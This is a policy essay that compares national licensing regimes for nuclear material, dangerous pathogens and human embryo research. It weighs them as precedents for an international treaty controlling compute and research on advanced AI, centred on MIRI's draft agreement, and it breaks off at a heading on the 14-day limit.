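# National Licensing and Review of Hazardous Research: Precedents for an International Oversight Regime

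## What international oversight of research would require

Many governments control scientific research that could cause serious harm. Depending on the country, a laboratory may need official permission to keep plutonium or anthrax, a biologist to work on human embryos, and an engineer to show certain designs to a foreign colleague. Almost all of these controls are national, though some implement treaty obligations. In recent years some AI researchers and campaigners have proposed extending such controls to research on advanced artificial intelligence, under international supervision, and they cite the older controls as evidence that states can do this. The strength of that evidence depends on what an AI regime would have to control.

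### Why research and not only products

Ordinary product regulation applies when a company offers something to customers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this can be too late for AI. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, but only a few of those chips to run it, and the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, the size of an ordinary laptop drive. If a model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, its developer could delete it but could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop such a model before anyone trains it.

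Computing power is the obvious thing to limit because AI chips are expensive, a few factories make nearly all of them, and large clusters are hard to hide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty whose main provision is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model.

A ceiling of that kind becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year, and Barnett collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If a treaty forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not restrict training below 10²² FLOP, then at threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today will fall to the unrestricted level in a little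 over four years. At twofold this would take about six and a half years, and at sixtyfold just over one. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

These yearly rates may mislead, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence, some of it extrapolated, that two innovations account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the move to transformers from an older kind of network, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both help mainly at large scale. If that is right, a cap on compute would slow much of the progress that would make the cap less effective, and small clusters would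 gain less than the averages suggest. This weakens the case for limits on research but does not remove it, because the next major method might not need a large cluster.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than "a few months". That timescale fits the faster estimates of progress. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls by a bit over 40 percent in half a year, and a treaty body could respond by lowering its thresholds.

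### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed model of such a regime is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. Four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published it in November 2025. MIRI thinks that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would most likely end in catastrophe if built with present methods. The draft is useful even to readers who reject that premise, because it specifies offices, thresholds and duties that vaguer proposals leave open.

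The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and either could veto its decisions. Other states would join as parties. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB), headed by a Director-General, would do the daily work under the council.

Article IV divides training runs into three bands. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run before it starts, give CTB staff access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The article forbids training above 10²⁴, although the CTB may make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art when the draft was written, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make secret runs difficult, the draft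 requires states to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities.

Article VIII deals with the research that would undermine those thresholds. It works in steps:

1. The text defines a category of Restricted Research. This includes methods for training general-purpose systems that would significantly raise their abilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute they need. It also includes ways of spreading training across many sites so as to escape monitoring, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays free as long as it does not advance general abilities.
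2. An office of the CTB called the Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, classes each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. The draft does not list which topics would fall on which side.
3. Controlled research may go on, but the government of the country must monitor it and make it available to the division for review.
4. Banned research must stop. States may not conduct it, must prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from conducting it, and may not help it along elsewhere. The ban extends to funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing.

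The wording of the first step greatly affects how many researchers the category includes. A parallel text, *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier AI, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under that wording, the category would include far more computer scientists.

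Article IX concerns enforcement. Each state must create or empower a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers working near restricted topics and tell them what is restricted, penalise violations, and provide a secure channel for people who discover a restricted result by accident. The United States and China could also interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work near them, and the researcher's home government could attend. They could monitor these researchers' employment and place permanent auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. (The website's *Article IX* also includes monitoring researchers' "whereabouts".) The training rules provide another check. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done restricted research.

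Interviews are feasible only if there are few people to interview. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. In a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to build confidence in compliance, including whistleblower rewards, automated code review, and advance registration of research plans. Scher remains uncertain how easily states could verify limits on research.

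Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development, and they kept the admission in the conference version published in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues, 2026). MIRI responds in its *Summary* of the draft that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public feeling might bring the change. That possibility is a reason to have a text ready, but it is not evidence that states would sign it. World leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence at the United Nations in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and asked for practical solutions.

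### Forms of permission

People often use "licensing" loosely for any official check on research, but it matters whether researchers must wait for an authority's consent to an experiment or only tell the authority about it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which the authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw | A driving licence, sometimes on condition that the holder wears glasses |
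| Registration | Entry on an official list that a person or institution must join before starting regulated work | A café owner enters the business on the local list of food premises before opening |
| Notification | A duty to tell an authority about an activity, without having to wait for its consent | An employer reports a new hire to the tax office, and the person starts work regardless |
| Prior review | Assessment of a plan before work starts, by a committee or agency that may advise or decide | A planning committee studies the drawings for a house extension before the builders arrive |
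| Funding condition | A rule that binds people only because they or their institution accept public money | A student on a state grant must stay enrolled full-time; a student who pays the fees privately need not |
| Prohibition | A ban with no permit on offer | Nobody can apply for permission to drive drunk |

Official names do not reliably show these differences. A register works much like a licence if the authority can refuse to list a laboratory or can remove it. MIRI's draft combines several of the forms. Reporting a training run is a notification, the inspectors' written approval is a licence, and Banned research falls under a prohibition. States must also keep a register of their large chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The draft has no funding condition, because its ban on paying for Banned research applies to everyone, whether or not they take public money.

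A control also has to apply to a site, a material, a person, an experiment, a piece of knowledge or a flow of money, and the choice largely determines where the gaps will be. A license for one building does not cover work that moves to another. Controls on a material are strong where nobody can do the work without it, which is why so much of MIRI's draft concerns chips. Vetting people misses newcomers. Rules about a type of experiment depend on somebody describing the experiment honestly beforehand. Controls on knowledge have to come before publication, because nobody can recall a paper that thousands have read. Governments can attach rules to their own grants fairly easily, but those rules do not reach a company that pays for its own research.

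### Six questions for any regime

Six questions allow a comparison of regimes as different as nuclear licensing and review by an embryo research committee. MIRI's draft gives precise answers to some of them but barely addresses others.

1. What triggers the control? For training, the draft uses a number that a developer can estimate before starting. For research it mostly uses an expected outcome, progress toward superintelligence, and Scher concedes that predicting where a line of research will lead is inherently difficult.

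2. Who must ask? The duty may fall on a scientist, an employer or a government. In the draft, states report training runs on behalf of everyone in their territory. Researchers may ask the Research Controls division whether their work counts as restricted, but no article obliges them to ask before they begin.

3. Who decides? For a training run, two inspectors do, and either can withhold approval. For research, it is the division, subject to a veto by either member of the Executive Council.

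4. How fast? The draft sets no deadline for approving a training run or for answering a researcher's question. It is much stricter about disputes between governments, where a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The rules themselves can change overnight: if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may redraw the boundary of restricted research at once, for thirty days, after which the change lapses unless the council approves it.

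5. What does a refusal mean? In some systems a refused applicant can revise the plan, appeal, or carry on with private money. Inspectors under the draft may ask for changes to a training run instead of rejecting it. A researcher whose topic the division has banned can request a new definition, but has no right of appeal and faces penalties under national law for carrying on.

6. What escapes? Some activities escape by design, such as small training runs and research on applications. Others escape because nobody can see them. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. That is half of what the draft lets anyone keep undeclared. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would sooner or later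 want a bigger and more visible cluster. AI systems that carry out research themselves are a harder problem, because they are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts. Scher does see one advantage here: close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of people.

### What counts as a close precedent

The commentary on MIRI's draft cites precedents for almost every article, from arms treaties to American secrecy law. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". They add that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms to be politically and practically feasible, but the strength of that claim depends on how similar the mechanisms are.

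A close precedent, strictly defined, controls a similar object by similar means, with similar legal force and at the same level of government. Many of the usual examples meet only some of these criteria. The resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, whom the draft mentions, resemble its embedded auditors in method and legal force. But the inspectors oversee reactors and answer to their own government, whereas the auditors would oversee research, and an American company would have Chinese auditors.

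Historical records can show whether states have imposed a particular control, but judging whether it would transfer to AI requires some account of why it worked where it did. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, and inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal its container. An advance in AI training, by contrast, is often a small piece of knowledge that is hard to secure, as Scher points out, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs.

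## Licences for sites, materials and people

One way to control dangerous research is to control a physical thing that researchers need. American nuclear law has worked this way since 1954, and Congress later built a similar system for dangerous pathogens. The nuclear system is stricter, mainly because plutonium is much easier to track than a bacterium.

### Reactors and fissile material

Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits anyone in the United States from making, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a reactor without a licence (U.S. Code, *Atomic Energy Licenses*, 2015). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, issues the licences. Universities and private companies need one whether or not they take public money. The Department of Energy does not, because it regulates its own research reactors.

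Section 104, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the terms for licensing research reactors. The NRC must refuse a licence if it thinks the reactor would endanger national security or public health and safety, or if it has reason to believe the applicant is under foreign ownership or control, although its current reforms include exceptions to the foreign ownership bar. Otherwise Congress told the agency to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that its duties allow, to leave room for varied research. Since 2019 a research reactor may also sell services and energy, but the law treats it as a business if those sales cover more than 75 percent of its yearly costs.

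The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* counted 31 such reactors in operation in November 2024, most of them at universities. The smallest produces a tenth of a watt of heat and the largest 20 megawatts, compared with about 3,000 megawatts for a typical power plant. Each licence covers running the reactor and possessing its radioactive material. The licence conditions, called technical specifications, require the institution to keep an independent committee that audits safety.

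Reactor operators need their own licences. A trainee must pass a written examination and a practical test, both set by the NRC, to receive a licence that lasts six years and is valid for only one reactor. An operator who moves to another university has to train on the reactor there and pass the tests again.

Quantity determines which controls apply to fissile material. The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* divides "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) into three classes by how useful it would be to someone making a bomb in secret. The table's weights for uranium include only the fissile isotope, while those for plutonium include all of the plutonium.

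| Category | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | – |
| II | More than 500 g | More than 1 kg | 10 kg or more |
| III | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | More than 1 kg |

A licensee cannot stay in a lower category by splitting its holdings between materials. For mixtures, the NRC adds the grams of highly enriched uranium-235 to 2.5 times the grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and a total of 5,000 or more falls in Category I, which has the strictest rules. A laboratory with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium is below the Category I limit for each material, but its total is 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, which puts it in Category I.

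Record-keeping starts much lower, at one gram, under the federal regulations in the eCFR. Some holders of larger amounts must also run an accounting system that the NRC has approved. According to the text on FindLaw, the system must confirm the amount and location of the material, resolve anomalies, and quickly establish whether a significant quantity is missing. For the most sensitive material, a significant quantity is more than one "formula kilogram", which is 400 grams of plutonium by the weighting above.

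The NRC inspects power plants most heavily and has kept resident inspectors there since the late 1970s, at least two to a plant. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the owner to give them an office on the site and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Visiting inspectors cover research reactors, completing a round of inspections every year at reactors of 2 megawatts or more and every two years at smaller ones.

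Those visits have missed problems, and the NRC has not always acted promptly on the problems inspectors found. In 2021 a fuel element overheated in the research reactor of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland because staff had not latched it properly. The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, then examined how the agency oversees research reactors. According to the NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General's Special Inquiry*, the inspector general found that in the five years before the accident, no inspector had directly watched NIST staff check that the fuel was latched. The inspector general also found that inspectors had noted early signs of fuel damage at Aerotest, a commercial research reactor in California, in 2005, 2007 and 2009, but the agency took no timely action. Fuel elements there later cracked.

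NRC staff replied that their existing procedures already covered the causes of the NIST accident, and that the public dose was under half a millirem, compared with a yearly limit of 100. They agreed to schedule visits so that inspectors see more of the risky work, but said this is difficult because a research reactor's plans depend on its experiments and change often, while a power plant's operations are fairly predictable. An AI laboratory's plans change at least as often, which is a reason to prefer the permanent auditors in MIRI's draft treaty to occasional visits.

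### The overhaul of the NRC

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gave the agency nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish. The revision must include fixed time limits for licensing. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), puts the limit at 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor.

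The NRC's overhaul of its rules is running late. In a May 2026 press release, the NRC (2026) said that five of 27 planned rules were final. At the start of September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker built from the agency's schedule, listed 15 rules that would become final only in 2027, most of them between January and March. Two weeks later the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

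On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a licence application with test data from military or Department of Energy demonstration reactors. It was the first major change to the reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A week later the NRC finalised a rule on contested hearings, in which opponents of a licence argue their case. These hearings often took years. They will now start during the technical review, and the NRC aims to resolve most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Neither rule lowers the safety requirements for applicants.

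The change announced on 12 November affects who checks the application. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts established by the Atomic Energy Act, will focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety questions.

Most of the NRC's rule changes concern power plants, but some of the unfinished ones would change the controls on research. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026) describes a May proposal covering materials that laboratories, hospitals and factories use. A June proposal, described in Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026), extends to fissile material, and the NRC calls the changes deregulatory. Under the September schedule, both would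 become final in February or March 2027. TRTR (2026), the association of research reactor operators, advised members to watch a planned rule for microreactors and other low-risk reactors. It also advised them to study the enforcement policy that the NRC revised in February 2026, because the revision could change how inspectors treat violations at their facilities.

Critics say the NRC has lost its independence through the overhaul. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, objects in particular that the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this, telling Reuters that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". The two claims are partly about different things, since the NRC may well decide each application on its merits under rules that the White House has approved.

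The episode shows a risk for any treaty that relies on national licences. A president could shorten the review and narrow the role of the independent experts without Congress amending the grounds for refusal in section 104. A state could similarly keep every licence that a treaty required but make the licences much easier to get.

### Select agents, step by step

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001 and made seventeen others ill. The following year Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, the basis of the present Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which covers threats to people, runs the programme with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which covers threats to livestock and crops.

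Control begins with a list of agents, and APHIS's *Biennial Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) sets out the legal criteria for the agricultural part: how harmful the agent is, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. Since 2018 the agency has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease more than the risk justifies. The law requires a review every two years, but changes to the list take longer. In March 2020 APHIS asked for comments on removing several agents. It received 224 and published its proposal in January 2024.

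The agents proposed for removal from the list included three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, goats and pigs. APHIS argued that modern farming and other safeguards limit their spread. All three were among the agents most widely registered with CDC in 2024, so removing them could change the legal position of a large share of the regulated laboratories.

Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent must register. The rules make exceptions for agents in their natural setting, but whether an exception applies can depend on intention. A farmer whose chickens catch avian influenza does not need to register, but a research facility must do so if it buys chickens from the same flock to expose healthy birds to them.

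Next the institution applies for a certificate of registration. It names a responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance, and lists the agents it will hold. Although the legal term is registration, the certificate works as a licence because the government can refuse or withdraw it, and possessing the agents without one can lead to civil or criminal penalties. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, published in September 2025, 230 institutions held registrations. Academic institutions made up 36 percent, state, local and other non-federal government bodies 29 percent, commercial companies 17 percent and federal laboratories 13 percent. Just over half had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. Tier 1 agents have the greatest potential for misuse and are subject to extra requirements.

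Even at a registered laboratory, each person must pass a security risk assessment before getting access. The FBI checks for legal disqualifications such as a serious criminal conviction or links to terrorism. The programme had 8,902 active assessments in 2024 and denied access to 18 people that year. These figures do not give a refusal rate, because the first counts all approvals in force and the second counts only one year's denials. The programme shows that a government can individually vet a workforce larger than MIRI's estimate of the technical staff at the leading AI companies.

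Vetting of this kind finds people with a bad record, but the man blamed for the worst known case did not have one. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a respected scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial. Tier 1 work now also requires an assessment of a person's suitability before access, which addresses this problem more directly than an FBI check does.

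Inspectors visit to check whether the institution follows the rules on safety, security and records. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, of which CDC did 119, APHIS 24, and the two agencies together 53. A newer summary from the Federal Select Agent Program lists 164 final inspection reports for 2025. A few kinds of experiment need separate approval in addition to the registration.

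If inspectors find serious problems, the agencies can put the institution on a corrective action plan, suspend its registration or revoke it. In 2024, two institutions were on a plan, and the agencies did not suspend or revoke any registrations. They referred one institution to APHIS's investigators and passed 14 security matters to the FBI. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors. None of the 273 possible releases reported led to illness or to spread outside a laboratory.

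A year without revocations could mean that laboratories behave well or that regulators hesitate to close them. The threat of enforcement is at least occasionally credible, even for a powerful institution. In 2019 CDC suspended the registration of the Army laboratory where Ivins had worked, after inspectors found failures in its biosafety procedures, including the treatment of contaminated waste water. The figures leave out anyone who holds a listed agent without telling the government, and forgotten samples in old freezers are a known problem.

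### Pathogen laws in Canada, Israel and Denmark

Other countries have written similar statutes. These also bind a laboratory that pays for its own work.

| Law | Who issues the licence | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (2009) | The Minister of Health, through the Public Health Agency of Canada | Handling, storing, producing, transferring or importing a human pathogen above the lowest risk group, or a listed toxin |
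| Israel, Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law (2008) | The Director-General of the Ministry of Health | Holding a listed disease agent or doing research on one |
| Denmark, biosecurity act (2008) | The Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, a government body | Holding or working with listed biological substances, equipment for spreading them, or related materials and know-how |

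Canada's law covers by far the most laboratories. It divides microbes into four risk groups and requires a licence for all but the lowest. The second group includes *Salmonella* and other organisms that ordinary hospital and university laboratories handle every day. Work with an unlisted organism also requires a licence if the organism's properties put it in one of the upper three groups. Canada requires personal security clearances only for a much smaller set of pathogens and toxins that the government regards as likely tools for an attack. The American programme, by contrast, covers a short list and checks everyone who has access. Canada also asks applicants who plan scientific research to explain how their institution will manage its biological risks, so regulators pay some attention to the research itself as well as to the stored materials.

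Israel's law goes further toward controlling research. An institution needs the ministry's authorisation to hold a listed agent, and an internal committee reviews research on these agents. A national council that includes scientists advises on the system. However, the law still applies only to listed agents, so it does not cover risky projects that use unlisted ones.

Denmark passed its law in the same year to address a different concern, that somebody might assemble a weapon from lawful parts. The law therefore covers equipment, such as certain sprayers and fermenters, as well as the organisms. It also covers know-how that could help someone make or use a biological weapon, so a company may need a licence even if it holds no dangerous cultures. The company must assess its vulnerabilities, write a security plan and name a person responsible for it.

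The Danish law is therefore the closest of these to what an AI research regime would need, but it controls know-how only in a narrow field, tied to a list of agents and equipment. An official can check whether a document explains how to produce a particular toxin, but there is no similar list for identifying "knowledge that would significantly advance AI".

### Scarcity and counting

Licensing a material gives strong control when the material is necessary for the work, hard to obtain elsewhere and impossible to copy. Plutonium meets all these conditions. It hardly exists in nature, and producing it takes a reactor and a chemical plant, both of which are difficult to hide. Most importantly, inspectors can check the amount held against records. If the records list 1,950 grams and the scale shows 1,500, an inspector knows there is a problem without understanding the research. Some material sticks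 in pipes and filters and every measurement has an error, so the rules specify how large a loss the system must be able to detect.

Pathogens are hard to control by licensing materials. Harris points out in *Dual-Use Threats* that they reproduce, so a small seed stock can become a large supply and limits on the quantity stored do little. Many also occur in soil or in sick animals, where a sufficiently skilled person could collect them without going through a registered laboratory. Toxins do not reproduce, and the select agent rules do exempt small amounts of some of them.

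The pathogen laws put so much weight on people and places because the theft of a trace of a culture will not show up in an inventory. The FBI therefore checks whether biologists are trustworthy, whereas the NRC examines reactor operators for competence. Checking trustworthiness is more intrusive than testing competence, and the results are much harder to verify.

AI involves both materials that are hard to copy and materials that are easy to copy. Chips resemble plutonium in that they are scarce and nobody can copy them. A graduated scale like the NRC's three categories could work for clusters of chips, and MIRI's draft uses similar bands. However, research reduces the computing power needed to train a given model by a large factor every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this way. Trained models are closer to anthrax, since anyone with one copy can make many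 more, and a thief can take a copy without leaving anything missing.

### A pathogen built from published data

The pathogen laws are based on the assumption that dangerous organisms come from existing samples of the same organism. This has become less true since 2002, when a team at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using the published genetic sequence. In 2018 a group at the University of Alberta described doing the same for horsepox, a far larger virus related to smallpox.

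The American select agent rules do not stop an unregistered laboratory from reading the public genetic sequence of a listed virus, but they do cover the later stages of building the virus from that sequence. APHIS notes that the regulations apply to genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The laboratory therefore breaks the law once it holds such material, even if no virus yet exists.

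Enforcement has not kept up nearly as well. When a virus comes from a registered laboratory, the government has several chances to notice, because the sender and receiver both need certificates and the programme must authorise the transfer. A synthetic virus has no sender, and making one leaves every registered inventory correct. Personal vetting does not help much either, because someone the FBI has refused access to samples can still read the same databases as everyone else. The government would have to learn of the work through a tip, an accident or an intelligence agency.

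A modified organism may not match any name on the list. Harris notes that countries developed fewer than two dozen agents for their weapons programmes during the Cold War, whereas synthetic biology allows an almost unlimited number of variants. Canada's risk groups handle this better than a list because they also apply to unlisted organisms. But someone still has to judge how dangerous the new organism is, and the scientist who made it is usually best placed to do so.

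One response is to find something else scarce to control earlier in the process. In synthetic biology this has been made-to-order DNA, because a fairly small number of companies sold most of it and could check what customers ordered. Major American and European suppliers began screening orders in 2009. When Harris wrote in 2016, screening was voluntary and machines for making DNA were already widely available. Licensing the suppliers or the machines would restore some control as long as the machines remain few enough to track.

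Even a perfect register of organisms and machines would have missed the experiment that Harris opens with. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that their attempts to develop a contraceptive for mice had unexpectedly produced a lethal form of mousepox. The work suggested how to build a highly virulent new pathogen. The danger came from what the researchers did to the virus. Mousepox does not infect people, so a regulator working through a list of human diseases would have had no reason to visit.

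## Prior approval of individual experiments

To stop the mousepox experiment, a government would have needed to review the plan before work began and have the power to reject it. Few governments review research this way, and those that do cover only narrow fields. The United States requires approval for a few kinds of experiment with select agents. The United Kingdom requires it for every project that uses live human embryos, and for research that could hurt a living vertebrate. These rules apply to both privately and publicly funded scientists, which makes them the closest thing to a licensing system for research itself.

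### Restricted experiments in the United States

A laboratory registered to hold select agents can do most experiments with them without further permission, but the regulations require specific prior approval for restricted experiments. Officials of the CDC division that handles these requests have published two studies of their own decisions. *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (Smith, Gangadharan and Weyant, 2015) covered 2006 to 2013, and a follow-up with the same title (Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2023) covered 2014 to 2021.

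The rule dates from 2005, when the government copied a short list of sensitive experiments from the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on genetic engineering into the select agent regulations. It now covers three categories of experiment. The first is making a select agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise the control of disease in people, animals or crops. The second is making DNA that contains the genes for a listed toxin, if the toxin kills vertebrates at doses below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The third, which the CDC added in late 2021, is making certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus.

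A scientist can look up how lethal a toxin is, but the resistance category needs more judgment because reviewers must decide whether losing the drug would matter. They consider whether doctors use it against the disease, whether other drugs would work, and whether doctors abroad rely on it even if American doctors do not.

The applicant describes the experiment, its aim, the containment and any animal work, and explains whether another method could avoid creating the resistance. If the request raises a new issue, the division convenes a committee of experts from across the government to advise its director. If the committee has already considered a similar request, the director decides by precedent. An approval covers one institution and one lead scientist, so a colleague elsewhere planning similar work must apply separately. Approvals also carry conditions, such as a level of containment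 or a requirement to destroy the research strains at the end.

| | 2006–2013 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 618 | 113 |
| Found to be restricted | 91 | 20 |
| Approved | 31 | 12 |
| Refused | 60 | 8 |

The 618 requests in the first period came from 109 institutions. In both periods, more than four in five requests did not need approval. Of those that did, the CDC refused 68 of 111, or about 61 percent.

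The CDC's decisions, however, split almost entirely by category. Over the sixteen years, it approved all 42 toxin experiments and refused 68 of the 69 that involved drug resistance. The exception was a study of monkeypox samples resistant to a new antiviral, which it approved because officials thought the value of testing the drug outweighed the risk. Most of the judgment therefore comes earlier, when officials decide whether a request falls under the rule. For drug resistance, this means deciding whether the experiment could deprive doctors of a treatment. In the second period, scientists asked about 37 experiments with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a bacterium that naturally resists several classes of antibiotic, and the CDC found that 36 of them were not restricted.

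The number of requests fell sharply between the two periods, and Smith and colleagues suggest that scientists had learned which experiments need review. A narrower rule may also have contributed. According to the revision history of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance* (2013), officials added a note in March 2014 that the toxin category then applied only to botulinum neurotoxin. In the earlier study, Shiga toxin had appeared in 16 of the restricted requests, more than any other agent. Removing a bacterium from the select agent list also narrows the rule, because making it resistant to a drug is then no longer a restricted experiment. *Brucella abortus*, which accounted for another 14 of those requests, is among the bacteria that APHIS proposed to remove in 2024.

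Few institutions do this kind of work. Only nine of the roughly 276 that were registered in an average year between 2014 and 2021 submitted a request that met the definition. The division referred four suspected violations to investigators between 2003 and 2013. *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that two of them led to penalties of between $40,000 and $1 million. The division referred none in the following eight years. The officials credit better training and may be right, but they are assessing their own programme and can count only the violations that somebody noticed.

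The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Aftergood that the rule was "the one small bright spot" in American oversight of pathogen research. But he complained that it covered too little and said the government should add experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. The government has since added only the SARS hybrids. For the wider class of experiments that could create such pathogens, it has relied on conditions on its funding, including a ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

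The mousepox experiment would still not need approval today. The virus is not a select agent, and the researchers did not add a toxin or drug resistance. Even a much broader rule might have let it through, because the Australian team did not expect to make a lethal virus and would honestly have described the work as developing a contraceptive for mice.

### A licence for each embryo project

Most experiments with select agents are lawful unless they fall into a restricted category. Under British law, by contrast, all research on live human embryos is unlawful without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created in 1990.

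Applicants start with an enquiry form and usually a conversation with HFEA staff, according to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*. They need approval from an independent ethics committee and must name a "person responsible" for ensuring that the centre and its staff comply with the law. The HFEA inspects the centre, and a licensing committee decides whether to grant the licence.

*The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, sets out the legal tests. The project must have a specific purpose, a clear end point and records that an inspector can audit. It must also serve at least one of eight aims in the law, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage or developing treatments for serious disease. One of the eight is to increase knowledge about embryo development, which almost any serious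 project could do.

The test of necessity is harder to pass. The HFEA may grant a licence only if it is satisfied that the research needs human embryos, so an applicant has to explain why animal embryos or cell lines would not be adequate. Researchers who want to create embryos for research, rather than use those left over from fertility treatment, must show an exceptional need. A review for the Nuffield Council found 121 published British studies that used donated embryos and only three that used embryos created for research.

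Regulators can also track the embryos, which are more easily tracked than bacteria and in this respect resemble plutonium. Donors consent to a named project, and the laboratory must destroy the embryos when the licensed work ends. Every centre with a research licence must report each year how many embryos it created, used or disposed of, a requirement the HFEA repeated in a notice for 2025. The numbers are small enough for this to work. Patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 and 675 in 2019, and a busy laboratory might use 300 a year.

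In November 2025, 18 projects held licences to use live human embryos. The HFEA mainly regulates fertility clinics. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) records 136 active clinics and research establishments, 92 inspections and 88 staff. Licensing decisions for clinics and research centres combined took an average of 60 working days from the inspection.

### The 14-day limit

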